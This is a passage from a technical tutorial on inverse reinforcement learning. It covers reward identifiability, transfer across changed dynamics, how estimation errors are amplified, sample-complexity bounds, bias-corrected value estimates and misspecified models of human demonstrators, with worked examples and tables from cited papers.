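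The tilt-seeking reward fails completely with the stronger motor. If the pole is upright, a push of size $u$ immediately reduces the reward by $2\gamma u^2$. With the original motor, the resulting tilt adds only $\gamma u^2$ at the next step, so pushing lowers the total reward. With the stronger motor, the tilt is twice as large and adds $4\gamma u^2$, so harder pushes always increase the total reward.

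Choosing $f=0$ gives the copying reward, $\lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, whose soft-optimal policy is $\pi_E$ under any dynamics. An inverse method that selects this reward therefore offers no advantage over behavioural cloning.

Assuming that the reward is quadratic, as is common in control engineering, does not remove the problem. Cao and colleagues analysed this case for systems with one state variable, linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, and found that two coefficients of $f$ are still free, in addition to a constant.

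### When the ambiguity is harmless

If the learner uses a reward only in the environment where the expert acted, it doesn't need the true one. Shaping adds the same amount, $g(s_0)$, to the total reward of every policy that starts in $s_0$. Every compatible reward therefore gives the same best policy and the same gap in total reward between that policy and any other. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching relies on a similar argument.

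This argument fails when the dynamics change, because the term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')\mid s,a]$ in the compatible reward was calculated for the old dynamics and no longer cancels against the values of the new next states. Cao and colleagues compare this with the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people's decision rules depend on the regulations they face, so a model fitted to their past decisions may not predict how they will respond to new regulations.

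How accurately the learner must know the reward depends on how much the environment changes. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves that demonstrations in one environment can be enough for sufficiently small changes. In the pole example, a 10% stronger motor does little harm even with the copying reward, since each step still removes 89% of the tilt. For exact transfer to a full range of dynamics, the learner must know the reward up to an added constant.

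The condition that the environment stays the same is also easy to violate. A robot's dynamics change when it picks up a heavier load. The dynamics also differ if a planner uses a simulator that does not match the machine on which the expert gave the demonstrations. Estimated dynamics can cause the same mismatch.

### Assumptions that narrow the set

Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state. Kang traces this approach to Magnac and Thesmar's work of 2002, and gives the example of a model of when to replace bus engines. The cost of a new engine is part of the model, so only the rewards of the other action remain to be inferred. If the known reward of action $a_0$ is zero, setting $R_f(s,a_0)=0$ gives

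$$f(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s')\mid s,a_0\big]-\lambda\log\pi_E(a_0\mid s).$$

This is the equation for the value of always choosing $a_0$ and receiving $-\lambda\log\pi_E(a_0\mid s)$ at each step. It has exactly one bounded solution, which determines $f$ and therefore the whole reward. But if the assumption that $a_0$ has zero reward is false, the recovered reward will be wrong. It will still reproduce the expert's behaviour in the original environment, so the error will go unnoticed until the dynamics change.

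Restricting the form of the reward can also identify it, but only if the restriction excludes the shaping terms. In the pole example, if the learner knows that the reward depends only on the tilt, the terms that contain $u$ must cancel. This requires $f(x)=-x^2$ plus a constant and leaves only the true reward. The same happens if the learner knows that the reward is a weighted sum of $x^2$ and $u^2$. But if the learner adds the product $xu$ as a third feature, the shaping terms are allowed again, and all three rewards in the table fit.

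Sometimes the data show that such a restriction is wrong. A result by Cao and colleagues implies that if the pole's expert pushed with an average of $-0.6x$ instead of $-1.1x$, no reward that depends only on tilt would explain its behaviour. In other tasks, restricting the reward to states is valid but still does not determine it. If the environment always alternates between two groups of states, adding $c$ to the reward in the first group and subtracting $c/\gamma$ in the second changes no decision, because the two amounts cancel over each pair of steps after discounting.

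Other methods select a single reward, which need not be the expert's. Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares criterion to pick one reward from the compatible set. Kamoutsi and colleagues add a normalisation that excludes constant rewards, and build the reward from a finite number of basis functions. The normalisation alone doesn't remove shaping, because it applies to the reward after subtracting a shaping term that the learner can adjust. These rules make the answer unique or at least non-trivial, which helps with computation and statistics, but they provide no evidence about what the expert wants.

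### Observing the expert under several dynamics

Watching the same expert in a different environment can provide more evidence about the reward. With the stronger motor, an expert who wants to avoid tilt pushes with an average of $-0.55x$, which rules out the copying and tilt-seeking rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if a constant is the only ambiguity common to both. Two discount factors can also be enough. In their task with 10 states, using the expert's policy for a discount factor of 0.25 as well as the one for 0.95 let them recover the true reward up to a constant and a small numerical error.

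*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a test of whether a certain matrix has rank $2n-1$, for two environments with $n$ states each. The test gives a yes-or-no answer, which can be misleading when the policies are known only approximately. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with a good state, which has reward 1 per step, and a bad state, which has reward 0. In the first environment, actions don't affect the next state. In the second, their only effect is that one action in the bad state makes staying there slightly more likely.

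This tiny difference is enough to pass the rank test. But the expert acts almost at random in both environments, so a reward with the opposite sign, which favours the bad state, fits the expert's behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, the agent can choose whether to leave the good state. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a temperature of 1, the expert would leave on 34% of its visits, and an agent with the reversed reward on 64%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank test with a measure of how much the environments differ, based on the angles between their sets of shaping terms.

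If demonstrations are expensive, it matters which environments the expert demonstrates in. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose. They assume a reward $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$ with known features $\phi$ and unknown weights $\theta$. For each environment $P$, they calculate the matrix of second derivatives of the optimal soft value:

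$$\mathcal{H}_P(\theta)=\nabla_\theta^2V_P^\star(\theta).$$

The curvature in a direction $v$, which is $v^\top\mathcal{H}_P(\theta)\,v$, measures how strongly the optimal policy changes when the weights move along $v$. If the curvature is zero, the policy doesn't change, so the demonstrations have the same distribution for every weight along that direction, and no number of trajectories can identify the right one. Shaping and rewards in states that the agent can't reach both produce zero curvature. In the original pole system, the direction from the tilt-avoiding reward towards the copying reward has zero curvature.

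The algorithm first collects demonstrations in each environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of $\theta$. It then repeatedly picks the environment with the most curvature in directions about which the existing data contain little information. After the first phase, the loss in any available environment with $n$ demonstrations is at most of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors. In a new environment there may be an additional loss that stays the same however large $n$ becomes, due to directions that have zero curvature in all the available environments but affect behaviour in the new one.

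Villin and colleagues tested the method on 100 random mazes with 49 states and three goals of unknown worth. When the learner cycled through the mazes, it needed 100 demonstrations to reach a certain worst-case loss. A version of the method without the first phase reached the same loss with 20, and the full method matched this version after about 60. When choosing mazes itself, the learner often picked ones in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert wandered at random in those mazes, which showed that all the reachable states were worth the same.

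In a second experiment, the learner had ten random environments with 20 states each and 100 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues measured the worst loss over 1,000 environments that the learner had not seen. The ten environments differed from one another to a similar degree in one version of the experiment and unevenly in the other.

| Method | Worst loss × 100, even differences | Worst loss × 100, uneven differences |
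|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice, both phases | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inverse method, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

With demonstrations from just one environment, the inferred reward transferred worse than a cloned policy. The formula for compatible rewards suggests a reason, since cloning is equivalent to choosing $f=0$ and another arbitrary $f$ can easily be further from the truth. Having several environments mattered most when they differed from one another by similar amounts. The choice among them mattered only when some differed more than others. When all ten environments carried the same information about the reward, every method, including cloning, performed about equally well in them.

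These experiments used small finite environments in which the learner could compute optimal policies exactly. The theory assumes a finite list of features, so for a continuous task someone would first have to choose features that can represent the expert's reward.

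## How does a small estimation error become a large error in the reward?

A convention such as fixing the reward of one action at zero selects one compatible reward. A learner that knew the expert's policy and the dynamics exactly could calculate this reward exactly. In practice it has only estimates, and the calculation can enlarge their errors because it takes logarithms of small probabilities, adds up errors over future steps, and may have to distinguish between rewards that lead to almost the same behaviour.

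### The logarithm of a small probability

Every compatible reward for a soft-optimal expert contains the term $\lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. Suppose the expert picks an action with probability $p$, and the learner estimates $p$ by the action's share of $n$ visits. The estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A small error in $p$ changes $\log p$ by that error divided by $p$, so the error in the logarithm is about

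$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}} .$$

With 1,000 visits and $p=0.5$, the typical error is 0.016 in the probability and 0.03 in its logarithm. With $p=0.01$, the errors are 0.003 and 0.3. The error in the rare action's contribution to the reward is therefore ten times larger, even though the error in its probability is five times smaller. Reducing the error in the logarithm to 0.03 would take about 99,000 visits.

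With 100 visits, the rare action is missing from 37% of datasets. Its observed frequency is then zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Learners avoid this by smoothing the frequencies or setting a minimum probability, but then the reward of an unseen action depends on the smoothing rule or the minimum chosen. If there are two actions and the learner adds one imaginary observation of each, the unseen action gets a log-probability of −4.6. If it adds a tenth of an observation of each, the result is −6.9.

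In a continuous space, the 1,000 visits must come from nearby states. If 10,000 recorded states fill a four-dimensional cube evenly, a smaller cube containing 1,000 of them has sides 56% as long as the original's. In eight dimensions, they are 75% as long. The learner must either average over states in which the expert behaves differently or work with far fewer visits.

How much the logarithm magnifies the estimation error also depends on the expert's temperature $\lambda$. If two actions have $Q$-values that differ by 1, the learner can estimate this gap as $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The standard error of this estimate is about $\lambda/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For 1,000 visits and a known temperature, the errors are as follows.

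| Temperature $\lambda$ | Probability of the worse action | Typical error in the gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.076 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | Worse action unseen in 96% of datasets |

An expert that acts almost at random reveals little about its preferences, while a very decisive expert shows which action is better but not by how much.

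### Errors that add up over future steps

If the convention sets the reward of action $a_0$ to zero, the unknown function $f$ in the compatible reward is the expected discounted sum of $-\lambda\log\pi_E(a_0\mid\cdot)$ over a run in which the agent always chooses $a_0$. If the estimated log-probability is off by $e$ in the same direction at every step of that run, then $f$ is off by

$$\lambda e\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{\lambda e}{1-\gamma}.$$

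The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 20 for $\gamma=0.95$ and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$.

Part of this error may cancel when the learner calculates the reward. Taking the formula for the compatible reward of $a$ and subtracting the one for $a_0$, which is zero, gives

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\pi_E(a_0\mid s)}+\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(s')\mid s,a_0\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(s')\mid s,a\big]\Big).$$

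If $f$ is off by the same amount everywhere, the bracket is still correct. But suppose $a$ and $a_0$ lead to different regions, and repeating $a_0$ keeps the system in whichever region it has reached. If the estimates are exact in one region and off by $e$ in the other, the second term is off by $\gamma\lambda e/(1-\gamma)$. With $\lambda=1$ and $e=0.03$, the error is 0.57 for $\gamma=0.95$ and almost 3 for $\gamma=0.99$. If the expert rarely takes $a_0$, $e$ may be 0.3, and these errors become 5.7 and almost 30. A reference action that the expert takes often is therefore safer.

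If the errors at successive states are independent with standard deviation $e$, they partly cancel, and their discounted sum has a standard deviation of $e/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. This is $3.2e$ for $\gamma=0.95$ and $7.1e$ for $\gamma=0.99$. In continuous spaces, however, estimates at neighbouring states use many of the same samples, so their errors tend to have the same sign. If the system moves slowly under $a_0$, the errors add up over many steps before the sign changes.

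The learner uses the estimated dynamics to average $f$ over the next states after $a_0$ when solving for $f$, and over the next states after each other action when computing the reward. If the estimated probability of any event is off by at most $\eta$, each average is off by at most $\eta$ times the range of $f$. That range can be $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the range of $\lambda\log\pi_E(a_0\mid\cdot)$, and solving for $f$ multiplies the error by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ again. For example, if $\eta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.95$ and $\lambda\log\pi_E(a_0\mid\cdot)$ varies by 1 between states, $f$ can range over 20 units, so one average can be off by 0.2 and $f$ by 3.8.

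These are worst cases, and the error in the reward can be much smaller with real data. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, inferred rewards from records of 731 illnesses, during which employed people decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. They set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero and repeated the analysis with three discount factors. The table shows the estimated rewards at the start of an illness, with the width of the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

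| Choice | $\gamma=0.90$ | $\gamma=0.95$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and see a doctor | −1.5 (0.8) | −1.3 (0.9) | −1.0 (1.1) |
| Stay off work, no doctor | 0.2 (0.5) | 0.5 (0.6) | 0.9 (1.0) |
| Stay off work and see a doctor | −1.6 (0.9) | −1.1 (1.2) | −0.4 (1.8) |

From the first column to the last, $1/(1-\gamma)$ rises tenfold, but the intervals become at most about twice as wide. The records average about seven days per illness, which may leave errors little time to build up. The estimates also change considerably with $\gamma$, which the learner has to assume because observed choices alone don't determine it.

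### Different rewards, almost the same behaviour

A reward can be hard to infer even if the expert is deterministic and the calculation involves no logarithms. One example is a system with one state variable, $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$, and an expert who minimises the undiscounted sum of $qx^2+u^2$ over an infinite horizon. Fixing the weight of $u^2$ at 1 sets the scale, so only $q$ is unknown. The expert's policy is $u=-Kx$, and the learner estimates $K$ from demonstrations.

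To find $q$ from $K$, write the lowest possible total cost from state $x$ as $wx^2$. The expert chooses $u$ to minimise $u^2+w(x+u)^2$, so

$$K=\frac{w}{1+w},\qquad\text{or}\qquad w=\frac{K}{1-K}.$$

The total cost is also the cost of the current step plus the total from the next state, which is $(1-K)x$:

$$w=q+K^2+w(1-K)^2 .$$

Substituting for $w$ gives

$$q=\frac{K^2}{1-K}.$$

The table shows what happens if the learner's estimate of $K$ is 0.02 too high.

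| True $K$ | True $q$ | Inferred $q$ | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 47% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 13% |
| 0.90 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 31% |
| 0.97 | 31 | 98 | 213% |

A small error in $K$ causes an error in $q$ about 99 times as large at $K=0.9$, compared with three times as large at $K=0.5$. If the estimate of $K$ exceeds 1, the inferred $q$ is negative, so no sensible cost of this form explains the behaviour. Numerical analysts call a problem *ill-conditioned* when small changes in its input cause large changes in its solution.

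This happens because the expert's behaviour barely changes with $q$ once $q$ is large. An expert who strongly dislikes deviations already removes most of $x$ in a single step, so a stronger dislike would barely change its actions. The demonstrations therefore contain little information about how large $q$ is. When $K$ is small, $q$ is roughly $K^2$, so the absolute error in $q$ is tiny but the relative error is large.

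Errors in the dynamics are magnified in the same way. If the learner models the next state as $x+bu$, the same derivation gives $q=K^2/(1-bK)$. If it estimates $K$ correctly but overestimates the strength of the motor by 5%, using $b=1.05$ instead of 1, it infers $q=14.7$ instead of 8.1 when $K=0.9$, and 0.53 instead of 0.50 when $K=0.5$.

### How much data does it take to find a compatible reward?

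Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, analysed a task whose state is a number between −1 and 1. The learner knows the expert's policy exactly, so its only errors come from estimating the dynamics. To do this, it can place the system in any state, try any of a finite set of actions and record the next state.

Dexter and colleagues write the transition density for each action as a weighted sum of products of basis functions, such as sines and cosines:

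$$P_a(s'\mid s)=\sum_{i,j}\phi_i(s')\,Z^{(a)}_{ij}\,\phi_j(s).$$

The learner estimates the first $k\times k$ weights from $n$ transitions and ignores the rest. From these it calculates, for any candidate reward, the advantage of the expert's action, meaning how much more discounted reward it would bring than each alternative. If the estimated weights are off by $\varepsilon$, the matrix from which the learner calculates the advantages is off by at most

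$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma\Delta)^2},$$

where $\Delta$ limits the sum of the absolute weights in any row of $Z^{(a)}$. The denominator is squared because a prediction $r$ steps ahead uses the estimated dynamics $r$ times, and each use adds an error. With $\gamma=0.4$ and $\Delta=1.1$, the error can grow by a factor of 6.4.

Whether this matters depends on a *separation parameter* $\beta$. A problem has separation $\beta$ if, for some reward whose coefficients have absolute values that add up to 1, the expert's action beats every other action by at least $\beta$ in every state. The algorithm looks for the smallest coefficients for which the estimated advantage is at least 1 at every point of a grid. If the error in the advantage matrix is $\varepsilon'$, these coefficients add up to at most $1/(\beta-\varepsilon')$, so the true advantage at a grid point is at least

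$$1-\frac{\varepsilon'}{\beta-\varepsilon'} .$$

This is positive if $\varepsilon'$ is below $\beta/2$. States between the grid points need extra margin, which depends on the grid spacing and how fast the advantage can change.

For sufficiently smooth dynamics and a trigonometric basis, the algorithm finds a compatible reward with probability at least $1-\delta$ from

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta^3}\log\frac{1}{\beta\delta}\right)$$

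sampled transitions. Estimating $k\times k$ weights with an error of order $\beta$ takes about $k^2/\beta^2$ samples, and $k^2$ has to grow as $1/\beta$ to keep the ignored weights small. Halving $\beta$ therefore multiplies the required data by eight, apart from the logarithm. In experiments on randomly generated problems, a smaller $\beta$ also substantially increased the number of samples that the algorithm needed.

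The conditions are restrictive for control tasks. Because probabilities sum to 1, $Z^{(a)}$ has an entry equal to 1 in any orthonormal basis that includes a constant function. The main theorem requires $\Delta<1/(2\gamma)$, so with such a basis it covers only discount factors below one half. At those discount factors, a reward two steps away counts for less than a quarter as much as an immediate one. In one experiment, Dexter and colleagues used $\gamma=0.7$ and $\Delta=1.45$, well outside this range, and the failure rate still fell with more data, as the theory predicts.

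Positive separation is also impossible in many smooth tasks. If an expert pushes left in some states and right in others, and the values of both actions change continuously with the state, the two actions are equally good at the boundary between those states, so $\beta$ is zero. The analysis avoids this by assuming the expert takes the same action in every state. Relabelling the actions so that "action 1" always means the expert's choice would make the dynamics jump at the boundary, which violates the smoothness assumption.

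Kamoutsi and colleagues allow continuous actions and any expert policy. They infer a cost $c(x,a)$, which the expert minimises, together with a function $u(x)$ that plays the role of the lowest possible total cost from state $x$. For an exact solution, no action can do better than $u$ predicts:

$$c(x,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(x')\mid x,a\big]-u(x)\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every }x\text{ and }a.$$

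The left-hand side must also add up to zero, with discounting, along the expert's own runs. If both conditions hold only to within $\varepsilon$, the expert's total cost under the inferred cost function is within

$$\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

of the optimum. An error of $\varepsilon$ at every step adds up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the error along the expert's runs adds another $\varepsilon$. The factor is 21 for $\gamma=0.95$ and 101 for $\gamma=0.99$.

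The algorithm cannot check the inequality at infinitely many states and actions, so it checks randomly chosen ones. The number of checks required grows as $\varepsilon^{-d}$, where $d$ is the total number of state and action variables. For the cart and pole with a continuous push, $d=5$, so halving $\varepsilon$ requires 32 times as many checks. For the Walker2d robot, with 17 state variables and 6 action variables, it requires more than eight million times as many. Dexter and colleagues also expect exponential growth with dimension unless the dynamics have a special structure, for example if the state splits into small groups of variables that evolve independently.

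This growth affects the computation and the simulator samples more than the demonstrations. If the learner approximates the cost with $n_c$ basis functions, it needs a number of demonstrations of order

$$\frac{n_c\log n_c}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2},$$

which depends on the dimension only through the number of basis functions and their size. The effect of the discount factor is large, however. To keep the expert within a fixed distance of the optimum, $\varepsilon$ itself must shrink roughly in proportion to $1-\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the number of demonstrations in the bound by almost 600, and each demonstration has to be about five times as long.

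Kamoutsi and colleagues tested the method on a noisy linear system with one state variable, one action variable and $\gamma=0.99$. In 1,000 repetitions, it needed far fewer samples than the theory requires. When it had to estimate the dynamics by sampling next states, it needed many more state–action pairs to reach the same reliability.

Both guarantees concern whether the inferred reward explains the expert's behaviour, and neither limits how far that reward is from the true one. In the example with $K=0.9$, if a learner infers $q=10.6$ instead of 8.1, the expert is still very nearly optimal under the inferred cost, even though $q$ is 31% too high.

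### How close is the estimate to the chosen reward?

Belomestny and colleagues do limit the distance to a particular reward, the one that their least-squares criterion selects from the compatible set. They assume continuous states, finitely many actions and a soft-optimal expert. The learner first fits the expert's policy by maximum likelihood, as in behavioural cloning. It then chooses the function $f$ that makes

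$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)+f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

as small as possible in mean square, averaged over the states and actions of the expert.

If the learner knows the dynamics and how often the expert visits each state, the second step doesn't enlarge the error in this average. The criterion removes from $\lambda\log\hat\pi$ everything that a shaping term could reproduce. This removal is an orthogonal projection, which can't lengthen an error. Whether the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears, as it did with a reference action, therefore depends on the convention and on how one measures the error.

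The average also reduces the effect of the logarithm. An action with probability $p$ has a squared error of about $(1-p)/(pn)$ in its log-probability, but its weight in the average is $p$, so it contributes about $(1-p)/n$, which is at most $1/n$ however rare the action is. The formal bound on the squared error has an extra factor of $\log(1/\alpha)+2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest probability that the fitted policy may give any action. This factor is 6.6 for $\alpha=0.01$ and 11.2 for $\alpha=0.0001$.

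Suppose the expert's $Q$-function is $m$-times smooth in $k$ state variables, and the learner has $N$ recorded steps. The root-mean-square error of the reward is then at most of order

$$N^{-m/(2m+k)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. This is the usual rate for estimating a function from noisy samples. Successive states are not independent, so the effective number of samples is $N$ divided by the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps after which the system has forgotten where it started.

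Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a better exponent in the worst case, even if it knows the correct function $f$, so inferring the reward is about as hard as estimating the policy when error is measured by this average. The lower bound assumes that the system can jump from any state to the neighbourhood of any other in one step, with a probability density that stays within fixed limits, so it doesn't cover deterministic dynamics.

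The average error can be small even when some errors are large. If the expert takes an action with probability 0.0001 everywhere, an error of 10 in that action's reward contributes only 0.1 to the root-mean-square error. States that the expert never visits contribute nothing, although a planner may later rely on the inferred reward there.

The discount factor matters again when the learner has to estimate the dynamics. Belomestny and colleagues approximate the transitions with a finite set of basis functions. An error in this approximation can change the projection by up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times its size, or 38 times for $\gamma=0.95$. The algorithm also averages over the expert's actions using the fitted policy instead of the true one. In the bound, this step multiplies the policy error by a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$. The factor $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ is 160,000 for $\gamma=0.95$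 and 100 million for $\gamma=0.99$. This is an upper bound with no matching lower bound, so the true effect may be far smaller.

### Correcting the bias in a policy's value

For many purposes, the learner needs only a summary, such as the total reward that a proposed policy $\pi$ would collect, and not the reward in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to estimate such summaries more accurately. They use the copying reward, $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ with the temperature at 1. Like every compatible reward, it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same.

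The obvious method is to estimate the expert's policy, take its logarithm as the reward and calculate the value of $\pi$. But flexible estimators smooth the data, and smoothing causes systematic errors that don't average out. The corrected estimate adds the average, over the recorded transitions, of

$$\rho(s)\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_E(a\mid s)}-1\right]+\rho(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_E(a\mid s)}\Big[\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\hat V(s')-\hat Q(s,a)\Big].$$

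Here $\hat r=\log\hat\pi_E$, and $\rho(s)$ is the discounted frequency with which $\pi$ visits state $s$, relative to how often $s$ appears in the data. The learner also has to estimate $\rho$.

The first part averages to zero if the estimate $\hat\pi_E$ is correct. If $\log\hat\pi_E$ is too low by a small amount $e$ for some action, the uncorrected value is too low by $e$ times the discounted frequency with which $\pi$ takes that action. The ratio $\pi/\hat\pi_E$ is then too high by a fraction $e$, and the first part adds the missing amount back. The second part corrects errors in the predicted future by comparing each $\hat Q$ with the observed reward and next state.

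After the correction, the remaining error consists of products and squares of estimation errors. If two estimates are each off by 0.1, the product of their errors is 0.01.

Van der Laan and colleagues ran simulations with two continuous state variables, four actions and nonlinear random dynamics. They estimated the value of a fixed policy and the value of an agent who re-optimises after a change in the available actions or the temperature, repeating each experiment 300 times.

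| Target | Trajectories | Bias, uncorrected | Bias, corrected | RMS error, uncorrected | RMS error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.120 | 0.118 |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 0.095 | 0.051 |
| Re-optimising agent | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 0.130 | 0.072 |
| Re-optimising agent | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 0.070 | 0.030 |

For the fixed policy, more data reduced the random variation in the uncorrected estimate but not its bias. At 10,000 trajectories, the correction removed most of the bias and barely changed the random variation, with a standard deviation of 0.049 compared with 0.048. The resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 97% of repetitions for the fixed policy and 94% for the re-optimising agent.

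The correction improves only the estimate of the chosen summary. The estimated reward at each state still converges at the slower rate for estimating whole functions. The correction also divides by $\hat\pi_E$, so it becomes unstable when the proposed policy often takes actions that the expert rarely takes. The theory rules this out by assuming that every action probability stays above a fixed minimum.

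The remaining products must also be small enough, which requires the error in the estimated log-policy to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories. At the usual rate of $n^{-m/(2m+k)}$, this means $m>k/2$. With two state variables, a policy with two bounded derivatives is smooth enough, but with eight variables the policy needs more than four.

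## What if the demonstrator does not behave as the method assumes?

To infer a reward, a learner needs a rule for how the expert chooses actions given a reward, such as the soft-optimal formula. Human demonstrators don't follow any such rule exactly. If the rule is wrong, a problem statisticians call *misspecification*, the inferred reward is generally wrong too, even if only one reward fits the data. More demonstrations reduce sampling error but not this bias.

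### The usual assumptions

An inverse method typically assumes the following about the expert:

- **Choice rule.** Some methods assume that the expert always takes the best action. Others assume that better actions are more likely. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, an action's probability rises exponentially with its optimal $Q$-value. The soft-optimal model is similar, but its $Q$-function allows for the expert's own randomness at later steps.
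- **Discounting.** The expert has a constant discount factor $\gamma$, which the learner knows.
- **Beliefs.** The expert knows the true dynamics.

People depart from all three. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites evidence that people are sensitive to risk and discount *hyperbolically*, so that a reward loses value quickly over the first few steps of delay and more slowly after that. If a reward is worth $1/(1+0.1D)$ of its full value after $D$ steps, the equivalent discount factor is 0.92 per step over 5 steps and 0.94 over 15, so no single $\gamma$ fits. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites studies in which people underestimated inertia and overestimated their control over random events. The Libero demonstrations suggest that people operating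 robots may not respond to the current state.

### Reading a bias as a preference

Suppose a demonstrator can go to a near goal worth 1, 5 steps away, or a far goal worth 2, 15 steps away. The demonstrator chooses once and is soft-optimal with a temperature of 0.1. The learner is given all of this except the worth $w$ of the far goal, so there is no reward ambiguity. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99.

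If the demonstrator's factor is actually 0.9, the near goal has a present value of $0.9^5=0.59$ and the far goal $2\times0.9^{15}=0.41$. The demonstrator therefore chooses the near goal 86% of the time. To explain this percentage, the learner solves

$$0.99^5-w\times0.99^{15}=0.59-0.41,$$

which gives $w=0.90$. It concludes that the demonstrator likes the far goal slightly less than the near one, when in fact the demonstrator values it twice as much. With 100 demonstrations, the typical sampling error in $w$ is about 0.03, and with 10,000 it is 0.003. The bias is 1.1 in both cases.

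| Difference from the learner's assumptions | Near goal chosen | Inferred worth of the far goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 2.00 |
| Discount factor of 0.98 | 0.3% | 1.77 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | 18% | 1.28 |
| Discount factor of 0.90 | 86% | 0.90 |
| False belief that the far route is blocked half the time | 71% | 1.00 |

In the last row, the false belief halves the expected benefit of the far goal, which affects the choice just as halving the goal's worth would.

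*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a similar example on a grid. A person who plans at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because a larger one is farther away than that. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In simulations with random tasks and a car, the demonstrators' biases harmed the inference far less when the learner modelled them correctly than when it wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality. Some biases even made the reward easier to infer.

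### Can a tiny model error cause a large reward error?

In the two-goal example, the reward error shrinks as the model of the demonstrator improves. Hong and colleagues asked whether this holds in general. They measured model error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's action distribution and the assumed one, and reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

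With continuous actions, a tiny error in the model of the demonstrator can provably ruin the inference of the reward. For any assumed model and dataset, one can construct a demonstrator who is as close to the model as one likes in every state, and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data, yet the squared reward error is more than half of its largest possible value.

In the paper's example, actions lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\theta$ determines whether high or low actions earn more. The learner observes a single action of 1 and infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. In fact $\theta$ is close to 0, but in a tiny interval around 1, the demonstrator's probability density is a billion times what the model predicts. If that interval is $10^{-12}$ wide, the demonstrator chooses an action inside it less than once in a thousand times, so the divergence between the model and the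 demonstrator's actual behaviour is small. With only a few discrete actions, making an unlikely action the most likely one would require a large divergence.

Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur at exactly the recorded actions. The demonstrator in the example would also almost never produce the dataset that misleads the learner.

They then prove a reassuring result under two conditions. Only one reward may fit the data, and both the true and the assumed policy must be *strongly log-concave*. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$ everywhere. If $\theta^*$ is the true parameter vector and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then

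$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{expert}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the policy that the assumed model predicts for the true reward.

The reason is easiest to see with unlimited data, where the learner picks the parameters with the lowest average log-loss under the wrong model. At the true parameters, this loss exceeds its minimum by at most the divergence. But at a distance $d$ from the minimum, the loss has risen by at least $cd^2/2$, so if the divergence is small, the true parameters must be close to the ones the learner picks.

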